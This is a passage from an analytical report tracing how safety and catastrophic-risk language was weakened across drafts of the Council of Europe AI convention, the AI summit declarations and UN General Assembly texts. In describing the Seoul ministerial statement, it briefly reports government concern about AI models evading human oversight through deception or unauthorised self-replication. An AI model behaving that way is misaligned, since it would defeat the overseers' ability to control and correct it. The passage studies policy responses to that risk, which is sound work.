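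Some of the old language moved to the explanatory report, which lists safety, robustness and accuracy among the things that measures on reliability should address. It also recommends that AI systems be "secure and safe by design". But by its own terms the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so its text carries less weight than the preamble. The preamble also lost its references to safety. In December, two of the three options for its closing paragraph mentioned safe AI or "technical robustness and safety", but the adopted version refers only to "trustworthiness".

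Japan's comment dates from some 18 months before the third reading, so it cannot tell us who insisted on the change at the end.

### Bans and moratoriums

In the zero draft, the chair proposed three bans. The first would have stopped public authorities from using biometrics to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, and the second would have stopped anyone from using AI for certain kinds of social scoring that decide access to essential services. The third would have covered any other use by public authorities that was incompatible with the core values of democratic societies.

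Three of the governments that commented in September 2022 questioned these bans. Malta argued that a treaty on technology was the wrong place to regulate activities such as social scoring. Sweden asked why the chair had chosen these particular uses, and Japan doubted that states could implement the article. Türkiye asked for more detail and wanted the committee to use its predecessor's work on risk levels and bans. The chair had deleted the bans from the revised draft by January, before the drafting group gave the new text its first reading and while most EU governments were still taking little part in the negotiations.

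The zero draft also contained a more flexible clause, which required parties to make it legally possible to impose a moratorium or ban on systems that posed an unacceptable risk, if no other measure would reduce that risk. The clause survived the chair's two rewrites, although the January version let national authorities judge when a ban was necessary. In December it was in brackets. The clause was weakened in the third reading, and the adopted article only obliges each party to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can therefore find a use incompatible with human rights, consider a ban and decide against it without breaching this article.

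### Risk management and testing

The zero draft envisaged one method of risk assessment for all parties, based on a model in an appendix that contained only the words "Under development". The chair dropped the common method from the January version, which only asked each party to give guidance to developers and users of AI. According to Digital Watch, the committee planned to keep developing a method after the convention's adoption, so the common method was postponed and left out of the treaty.

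The best match in this record between a state's comment and a change in the text concerns preventive measures. The zero draft required developers and users of risky systems to apply "all necessary" measures. Sweden asked why it did not use "sufficient" instead, and the January text used that exact word, though the chair may have had other reasons for the change.

Neither of the first two drafts included testing before first use. The chair introduced it in July 2023 in a list of eight requirements for national rules on risk, which also covered recording harmful effects and publishing information about risk management. The December draft repeats the list almost word for word, all in brackets. The list still uses the older phrase "design, development, use and decommissioning", which the states had replaced in most of the other articles, so the drafting group had probably done little work on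 it by then.

Testing is the only one of the five provisions that clearly improved after the chair first proposed it. In the third reading, it became a separate requirement, and it now also applies when developers significantly modify a system. It still applies only "where appropriate", and the article does not specify what the tests should look for, who should run them or what happens if a system fails. The explanatory report suggests that testing may include access for independent auditors.

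The other requirements were weakened or removed. The duty to require "sufficient preventive and mitigating measures" became a duty to adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that harmful effects are "adequately addressed". The requirement to publish information disappeared, as did the instruction to consider how long a harm would last and whether it could be reversed. The explanatory report still mentions these points but does not make them obligatory.

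### The dispute over private companies

Under the zero draft, parties would have applied the convention to AI systems regardless of whether public or private actors developed or used them. Statewatch's page mistakenly describes this draft as covering only the public sector. The revised draft kept the zero draft's wording and also obliged parties to ensure that developers and users applied safeguards. In July the chair removed both the reference to private actors and the article on developers and users. Read literally, the July text still covered companies, because it applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

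By June 2023, the United States was pressing for a convention that covered only the public sector, with states free to extend it to companies. *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a Euractiv article from that month, presented this as an attempt to water down the treaty. According to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, the European Commission insisted on covering companies, but the need to keep Canada, Japan and the United States on board weighed against this. Statewatch noted that the United Kingdom, unlike several other delegations, had not asked in its comments for the treaty to cover the private sector.

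The December draft set out the disagreement over private companies as three options. Option A covered both public and private activities. Option B applied the convention to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked parties to take "appropriate steps" on private companies. Option C covered everyone in principle but let parties deal with private companies "progressively". More than 90 organisations and academics signed an open letter asking the negotiators to cover both sectors equally, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy supported this call in a statement.

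The states settled on something close to Option B in the third reading. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way consistent with the treaty's purpose, and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main chapters or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, this duty is binding, but parties can meet it through administrative or voluntary measures. After the committee finished the text, an official of the advocacy group said in another CAIDP statement that it was disappointing that the treaty did not fully cover the private sector, where the systems with the greatest impact are.

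This compromise also weakens the other provisions. The requirement to test AI systems before first use became stronger in the third reading, but a state must apply it to ordinary AI companies only if it chooses to apply the chapter containing it. Since private companies build most of the leading models, the narrower scope probably reduced the convention's safety content more than any single weak verb did.

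In return, the supporters of full coverage got a new article, absent from the December draft, that obliges each party to report within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public and private activities. According to the explanatory report, the drafters also expect states that choose other measures to change their approach as their regulation of companies evolves. But a party may amend its declaration at any time, so it could also move away from full coverage.

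### National security, defence and research

National defence was outside the convention's scope from the start because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work. In 2022 Japan asked whether anyone could separate military from civilian AI at the design stage, when most systems can serve both purposes. The July draft's article on scope did not exclude defence, but a proposal to restore the exclusion appeared in December, and the adopted convention repeats the statute's language.

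The early drafts had no general exemption for national security. The zero draft treated national security only as a reason to restrict certain individual rights, such as the right to human review of an automated decision. In July the chair listed it as one of the grounds for exceptions to the principles, if parties' existing law already allowed them. The Euractiv article reported in June 2023 that the participating countries were discussing a wider exemption, and the December draft has four versions of one. The broadest would let each party take whatever measures it "determines are necessary" to protect its security.

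The adopted exemption is less extreme but still broad. A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Three of the four December versions referred to "essential" security interests, but the adopted text omits that word. The explanatory report is meant to limit the exemption. It says the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and dual-use systems when they are intended for purposes other than national security.

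Successive drafts moved from covering research to exempting it. Two principles in the zero draft expressly covered research. Sweden asked why the second, on sustainability and the environment, covered research when the later principles did not. In the January draft, the principles no longer covered research. In July, the chair exempted research and development unless testing or use could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The final version exempts work on systems "not yet made available for use", with a similar exception.

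The research exemption makes sense for harms such as discrimination, which mostly occur when someone uses a system to make decisions. It is less suitable for dangerous capabilities, because thieves could steal a very capable model, or its developers could lose control of it, before release. A government could use the proviso on testing to cover such a case, but the treaty does not clearly oblige it to. The treaty still requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research.

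### The price of wide membership

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the legal scholar Stoyanova uses the negotiating documents to show that protection weakened during drafting. The comparison above supports this finding, with testing as the main exception. Negotiators also dropped other provisions. The December draft included a bracketed duty to protect whistleblowers who report on AI, but the adopted text has none. The early drafts suggested that parties could agree to take disputes to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice, but this was gone by December.

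In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) attributes the treaty's very general and abstract provisions to the need to accommodate diverse legal traditions. According to the explanatory report, the drafters deliberately wrote the principles "at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances change. Stoyanova also sees them as useful guidance for the further development of human rights standards.

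This defence can explain why the treaty does not prescribe one method of risk assessment to countries with different legal systems. It does not explain the company opt-out or the security exemption, since a general principle can apply to companies as easily as to ministries. Those look more like concessions to keep particular states in the talks. In terms of the previous section's worked example, the negotiators accepted a lower number on the scale so that a reluctant state would not leave.

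Whether the trade was worth it depends on who joins. If the United States never ratifies, the others will have weakened the treaty for a state that it does not bind. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, in Vilnius, but the convention enters into force only three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The zero draft had required six ratifications, including four by members. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025).

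### Catastrophic risk and the mandate

None of the five versions contains a catastrophic-risk provision. The zero draft's preamble lists the dangers the chair had in mind: mass surveillance, information distortion, discrimination, a general weakening of human agency, electoral interference and digital exclusion. The chair wrote this list five months before the release of ChatGPT. No later draft mentions mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control over AI, so the states had no clause on either to remove during negotiations.

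The mandate largely explains the convention's safety content. The explanatory report limits the convention's purpose to matters within the Council's remit and focuses on systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Defence was also excluded, so the convention could not cover military AI. A delegation that wanted a clause on biological weapons could have expected to be told that it belonged elsewhere.

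But the mandate did not rule the subject out completely. Human rights law obliges states to protect life, so a willing government could treat a model that could help someone start a pandemic as a risk to human rights. It could then assess the model under the convention's rules on risk management, which refer to the severity and probability of potential impacts. The explanatory report comes closest to the subject of control in its discussion of human oversight of automated decisions, where it suggests, where appropriate, "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". It also lists the declaration of the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which dealt with the risks of the most advanced AI, among the texts that inspired the negotiations.

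The provision on health could most easily have supported such a reading. In January 2023 the chair proposed a duty to preserve public health and the environment in the application of AI. The July draft had no such article, but the December draft had one again, with the reference to the environment, but not to health, in brackets to mark it as disputed. Three months later the article was gone, and the preamble only encourages "consideration of the wider risks", including those to health. The cover note to the December draft had warned that every provision, bracketed or not, was still subject to "preliminary scrutiny reservations", which means that governments had not finished checking it.

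States could still add a catastrophic-risk provision. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the conference of the parties can consider supplements and amendments. But an amendment takes effect only when every party accepts it, so any party could block it. A separate protocol could avoid that problem, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

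## The AI summit declarations, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The Council of Europe's negotiators had no clause on catastrophic risk to remove, but governments did write about such risks in the declaration from the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi also produced declarations, but those from Paris and New Delhi contained no language on catastrophic risk. None of these texts is legally binding, so governments gave up very little by signing them.

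### How a host writes a declaration

A summit has no treaty-making mandate and no formal rules of procedure. The host government chooses the theme, drafts the text and sends it to other governments, which comment over a few weeks. Delegations never go through the draft together, and officials have usually finished it before the leaders arrive. A government that dislikes the result can decline to sign, and the others can go ahead without it. Governments can also sign late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley text in October 2024.

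Summit hosts do not publish drafts of the declarations or the comments on them. The best public record comes from the European Union, because the European Commission needs the approval of member governments in the Council of the EU (a separate body from the Council of Europe) before it endorses a declaration for the EU.

The Bletchley text was ready a week before the summit. The register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023) lists a "final version" on 25 October 2023, and the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023) records that all EU governments had voted for it by 30 October. Preparation for the Seoul summit was more rushed. According to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission learned only "at a late stage" which documents the organisers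 wanted signed. EU governments discussed the drafts on 8 May 2024 and received final versions on 13 May, eight days before the summit.

For the Paris summit, the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists three discussions of successive drafts in January 2025 and a final version on 4 February. The Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that Austria sent written comments on 31 January. These papers give dates and late versions of the text, but they do not record what the United States or China asked for.

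In the worked example about chairs, consensus holds all five states to E's limit of 2. A summit host can instead choose between a text at 8, which every state except E would sign, and a weaker text at 2, which all five would sign.

### What happened to the risk language

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They wrote that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were "especially concerned" about such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

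The commitments were much softer. Governments resolved to cooperate more closely to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks, and each would develop its own policies. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities.

The Seoul summit produced two main texts in May 2024, both reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general declaration that mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a far more specific text. They recognised that "severe risks" could come from a model able to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised the risk of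 a model evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by replicating itself without permission.

The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Governments came closer here than at any other summit in the series to a complete catastrophic-risk provision, because they named the dangers and began work on a threshold. But they included no prohibition or verification. The weapons sentence covers only non-state actors, and the ministers did not list cyberattacks among the severe risks. China did not join (MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024), and neither did Brazil or Ireland, although all three had endorsed the Bletchley text.

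The Paris statement of February 2025, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has one short paragraph on trust and safety. Its signatories "commend the role" of the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they promise to address are those to "information integrity". The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds by the Paris summit, but the statement contains no thresholds and no new date for them.

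In the "Secure and Trusted AI" section of the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, governments recognise "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. They add that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important. The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times but does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". "Risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley text and once in the Paris one.

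| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large-scale harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | "issues of control" | Models that "evade human oversight" | Absent | Absent |
| Biological misuse | Concern about "biotechnology" | Chemical or biological weapons | Absent | Absent |
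| Cyber misuse | Concern about "cybersecurity" | Absent | Absent | Absent; only "security in AI systems" |
| Risk thresholds | Absent | Governments "plan to collaborate" to identify them | Absent | Absent |
| Typical verbs on risk | "are especially concerned", "resolve" | "recognize", "acknowledge", "plan" | "commend", "note" | "recognize", "noting" |

An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), described the New Delhi text as cautious about dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the text mentions none of these dangers.

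### The New Delhi draft of 10 February

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a restricted paper sent to EU governments on 10 February 2026, eight days before the leaders' meeting, with a "revised" draft attached. The adopted text is in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). None of the differences between the two texts concerns safety, and the section on secure and trusted AI is the same word for word.

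The only changes were tiny. The blank space for the number of countries disappeared, and the names of the endorsers replaced the placeholders A, B and C. "Complimentarily" became "complementarity", "work to fostering" became "work to foster", and "centered" became "centred". Someone also added a comma to the section on science. The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), which the Council circulated on 13 February, also matches the draft of 10 February. The text was already settled when it came up on the EU ambassadors' agenda for 18 February.

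The safety content was therefore settled before 10 February. The label "revised" means there was at least one earlier version. Without it, we can't tell whether India's first draft mentioned catastrophic risk and a foreign government objected, or whether India never included it.

India's government then delayed the release by a day, to 21 February, to get more signatures, but did not change the wording. On 20 February the technology minister expected at least 70 signatories (Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026). AFP reported 86 countries the next day. The embassy lists 87, plus the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development. By March, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put the total at 91 countries and organisations.

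The Paris text did change at the last moment, though again not on safety. In the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated three days before the summit, participants "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the adopted statement, they instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums. This replaced a claim to have done some work with a phrase close to the UN's neutral "takes note of".

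### The refusals in Paris

Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the declaration in Paris, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. According to AFP, the United States objected that regulation could hold back innovation. Vice-President J.D. Vance also complained about "hand-wringing about safety" during his visit.

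That complaint hardly fits the Paris statement, which contains very little about safety and far more about governance. The signatories listed better coordination of international governance among their priorities and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on the subject. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, a goal unlikely to have appealed to a government defending its largest technology companies.

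The New Delhi text does not contain the word "governance", and it twice promises respect for national sovereignty or national laws. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States endorsed the declaration. Commentators at Brookings suggest that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global structures. If so, removing the language on governance and adding the word "voluntary" probably did more to win American endorsement than any change India made to the language on danger, most of which had been dropped a year earlier.

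The British refusal is harder to interpret from the texts. As the host of the first summit, Britain had an obvious interest in the safety language that Paris dropped. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less of it, so stronger safety wording cannot have been a fixed condition of its signature. China also endorsed the New Delhi text, although Perrigo reported that the country was almost absent from the event, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

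### The host's theme or the price of signatures?

One explanation for the decline is that each host wrote about what interested it. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. The Paris meeting, called the AI Action Summit, had five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. In the Council of the EU's note *AI Action Summit* (November 2024), France began its rationale with the "huge" opportunities of AI. India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, including trustworthiness.

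*The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes each summit as a tussle between the host's aspirations and the AI companies. The essay, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, concludes that the original vision of a safety summit "has diluted over time".

The best evidence for this explanation is that in May 2024 France and India both signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which includes sentences about biological weapons and about AI that escapes human oversight. The surviving versions of the texts they drafted themselves contain no such sentences.

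The other explanation is that hosts weakened the language to gain signatures. The number of countries grew from 28 at Bletchley Park to 87 in New Delhi while the language on danger disappeared, but the pattern is not consistent. The Seoul leaders' declaration had the fewest signatories and is weaker on danger than the ministers' statement, which had almost three times as many. China accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley Park in 2023. Of the 27 countries whose ministers signed in Seoul, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so India did not need to drop the Seoul language to satisfy most of them, unless they had changed their minds.

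The United States had clearly changed its position. The administration that signed in Seoul left office in January 2025, and its successor might well have refused a text with risk thresholds. Many of the newer signatories also came for other reasons. Commentators at Brookings link the turn away from safety to a widespread desire for access to AI and a fear of being excluded from it. Countries with these concerns may have no objection to a paragraph on pathogens, but they have little reason to work to keep one.

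On balance, the host's choice of theme explains the main loss of risk language better than the pursuit of signatures does, because that loss happened in Paris. If France cut the language to win signatures, it did badly, since the two governments that had done most to start the series did not sign. The pursuit of signatures seems more important in New Delhi, where the host held back the text for a day to add signatories. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a host that wants many developing countries to attend will tend to choose development as its theme.

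Observers disagreed about the significance of the larger number of signatories. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that the breadth of support, and especially the American signature, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Her inference is too quick, because a text can also win wide support by having little content. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to turn them into binding law. But the New Delhi declaration contains no wording that a binding law on catastrophic risk could use.

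### What the companies promised

At each of three summits, companies or governments also issued a separate, voluntary text about what companies would do. At Bletchley Park, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes* (2023) records that they recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks.

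In Seoul, 16 companies went further than any government. According to Agence Europe's *At AI Seoul Summit, Member States and internet multinationals make safety commitments*, they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the only promise in the series to refrain from building something. It covers development, which the Council of Europe's convention largely leaves out, as well as release.

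Each company sets its own thresholds, however, and no government can enforce them. The Seoul ministers planned to define thresholds together with industry, which could have given the companies a common standard, but no later declaration took up the plan.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments dropped the subject of dangerous models. In the first, companies undertake to produce evidence on how people use AI and its effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns better AI for under-represented languages. Perrigo noted that these commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on risk. Each new host was therefore not obliged to carry the Seoul promises forward, and they survive only to the extent that the companies keep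 them.

Experts still discuss some of the lost content. The International AI Safety Report, which its chair Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi, discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer takes a set precaution once its model reaches a given capability. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the report.

### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

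Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out the plans. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promises to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. Switzerland could therefore return to the Seoul language. The theme does not suggest that it will, though "trust" is broad enough to include that language.

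Britain is trying to bring loss of control back into international agreements through a different forum. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker an agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on the core principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the agreement would be called the Manchester Compact and would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

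An agreement that made disclosure and independent checks duties for governments to uphold would go beyond anything in the four declarations. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Krasodomski (2026), in the Chatham House analysis *How the UK should push for safer AI*, considers both the United States and China necessary.

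Much will depend on the form Britain chooses. G20 leaders normally adopt their declarations by consensus, so Britain would be the chair who cannot write anything stricter than E accepts. The headline in Enikos refers instead to a "coalition of the willing", in which, as with a summit declaration, willing states would sign a stronger text and the rest would stay out. But a coalition without the United States or China would leave out the countries where companies build nearly all of the most advanced models. As Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo, those two "don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in".

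Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament. Other governments can therefore weaken or delay the Compact knowing that Britain has no domestic rules to use instead.

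## The UN General Assembly's texts on AI

All 193 UN member states can take part when the General Assembly negotiates a text, so the drafters can't exclude a reluctant government, as a summit host can. This process produced the AI chapter of the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 political agreement on digital technology, and an August 2025 resolution that created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Neither text obliges a state to reduce any particular risk from AI. When the drafters first rewrote the Compact, they cut the sentence that came closest to naming catastrophic risk.

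### Drafting by co-facilitators

Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, co-facilitated the talks on each text. Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact. Spain and Costa Rica led those on the resolution, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

After one or more readings of the zero draft, the co-facilitators issue a numbered revision in their own wording. They repeat this until they think the text is close to acceptable, then put it under a silence procedure. Because the revisions are clean texts, readers can see what changed but not who asked for it, unless someone reports which governments broke the silence.

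The timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page shows that negotiations on the 2025 resolution concentrated on the early drafts. Delegations held five readings of the zero draft of 19 March and three of the first revision. The timetable lists one consultation on the second revision and no meetings on the third or fourth, although observers expected a last informal round in late June. Delegations therefore had far fewer chances to reverse changes made in June than changes made in April.

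### The AI chapter of the Global Digital Compact

The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, opened its AI chapter by recognising "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown". It proposed an international scientific panel to assess risks and opportunities independently, report every six months and, "as necessary, provide early warning". An annual dialogue would bring together outside experts and staff of government AI safety institutes. The dialogue's tasks would include promoting standards on "non-military AI safety", including those developed through the AI summits.

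In the first revision, which Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces, the co-facilitators removed the six-month interval, the early warnings and the sentence about risks for humanity. But they strengthened the text in other ways. The panel was now to help develop "mitigation measures", and a contact group of government officials responsible for AI safety replaced the dialogue. The officials would have met every year to build shared understandings of risk management and safety frameworks.

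Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* described the next version, of 26 June, as lighter in some places and stronger in others. The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), no longer included the contact group or the mitigation measures. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", had replaced the group. The panel would "promote scientific understanding" through assessments of impact, risk and opportunity. States would assess AI's effects on sustainable development and on the wellbeing and rights of individuals, whereas the zero draft had referred to all societies. The word "safety" remained mainly in an appeal to technical standards bodies.

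None of these versions set the panel's size, specified who would choose its members or gave it a right to make recommendations. The drafters left the first two points to a later resolution.

### Who broke the silence

The co-facilitators circulated the third revision of the Global Digital Compact on 12 July 2024. Delegates had 72 hours to object under the silence procedure, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3*. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) reports that the objectors included the European Union, the G77 (the main bloc of developing countries), the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. It adds that the UN never officially published this revision, which became known through a leak, and that non-governmental groups had no formal role from then on.

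A fourth revision went under silence on 27 August, and two days later the co-facilitators announced that it had failed too. Surasky (2024), who blogged about the talks, lists Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as objectors. Some objections were that the text omitted a sentence on digital companies' respect for the laws of the countries where they operate and an explicit prohibition of "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN phrase for sanctions imposed by individual states. Internet governance was also disputed. The DNS Research Federation noticed that the fourth revision no longer said such governance "must remain" global, only that it would continue to be.

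The co-facilitators then stopped trying to satisfy every state. Surasky reports that states had objected to more than 20 paragraphs, but the text that the co-facilitators sent to the UN's Summit of the Future on 9 September differed from the August version in only one paragraph. The Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future.

The clause on the scientific panel stayed almost unchanged through both failed silence procedures. The adopted wording, in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, differs from the July wording mainly by adding "Independent" to the panel's name. The co-facilitators rewrote the drafts after closed consultations, and by July the early warnings, the mitigation measures and the sentence about risks for humanity were gone. No state had to object to them publicly.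 Once a weaker text is under silence procedure, its critics have to break the silence to restore a sentence, and no state is reported to have done so for AI safety language.

### The panel in six versions

In February 2025, the co-facilitators summarised the first consultations in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which again included early warnings. The panel was to assess AI's "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks", scan the horizon and warn about rapidly evolving technologies. But the paper did not necessarily propose wording, and the zero draft three weeks later had no early warnings.

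| Version (2025) | Members of the panel | Its main product | Text that states would negotiate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General, plus 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | Annual report; assessments cover "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" | None |
| Revision 1, 15 May | 40, chosen by an independent committee | "Policy-relevant" annual report on existing research | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
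| Revision 2, 4 June | 40, appointed by the Assembly from the Secretary-General's list | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual report | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Same, with at most two of one nationality | Same, now "evidence-based" | An Assembly resolution before the review |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Same, with at most two of one affiliation | Same | A negotiated declaration |
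| Adopted, 26 August | Same, with at most two of one nationality or affiliation | Same | "Common understandings" as an input to the review |

In the zero draft, the 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General would have controlled everything the panel published, while the 40 advisers elected by states would only have contributed. The first revision merged the two groups into one panel of 40 chosen by a new committee, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project. The second revision abolished the committee. These changes gave states more influence over who sits on the panel, although they appoint members from a list that the Secretary-General writes.

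The rule on conflicts of interest shows that a weakened provision can be restored. The zero draft requires candidates to disclose their interests, but the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only "encourages" them to do so. The third revision, issued three weeks later, "requires" disclosure again, and the adopted text keeps that verb. The EU may have influenced this change, since it told the Assembly that it had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific independence.

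No version expressly allowed the panel to make recommendations. The second revision ruled them out by calling the panel's report "non-prescriptive", similar to the wording the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for its own reports. The panel can describe what happens when a model evades human control, but it is not supposed to tell governments how to respond.

The drafters also narrowed what the panel studies. By the first revision, they had removed the word "capabilities" and given the panel the task of synthesising and analysing existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce had asked for a clear statement that the panel would not do new research (ICC, 2025). The new wording largely met this request, though others may have wanted the same thing. The panel can still cover dangerous capabilities by treating them as risks, but it can't easily run its own tests and must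 rely on what companies, institutes and universities publish.

The G77 and China said in June that they could not support the second revision, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). They wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies. The third revision expanded the two words "capacity gaps" into a promise on access to AI applications and high-performance computing, and added a paragraph on UN support for developing countries' capacity. It also added open-source AI to the Dialogue's topics. This is the clearest case in the record of a bloc refusing a draft and winning a concession in the next one, though the concession did not concern risk.

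### Military AI and catastrophic risk

The operative paragraphs of the zero draft did not exclude military AI. The second revision added a reference to the non-military domain in the preamble, where it described the Compact. The third excluded military uses from the scope of the resolution itself. The fourth extended this limit to all activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept this wording.

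The limit appears only in the preamble, but a delegation could still cite it whenever the panel approached a military subject. Global Partners Digital warned that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems. The panel can probably still study whether a commercial chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen, because the chatbot is civilian. It would have much more difficulty studying AI in nuclear command systems. States discuss autonomous weapons separately in Geneva.

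Neither the adopted resolution nor any draft from the second revision onwards mentions catastrophic harm, mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. The closest references are two topics for the Dialogue, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight". The fourth revision changed oversight "in compliance with international law" to "in a manner that complies with international law", with no obvious effect on the meaning.

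### The last weeks

On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, put the fourth revision under silence until 1 p.m. the next day, a much shorter period than the 72 hours allowed for the Compact. States evidently did not agree to that revision, because the files attached to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) include a fifth revision dated 1 August.

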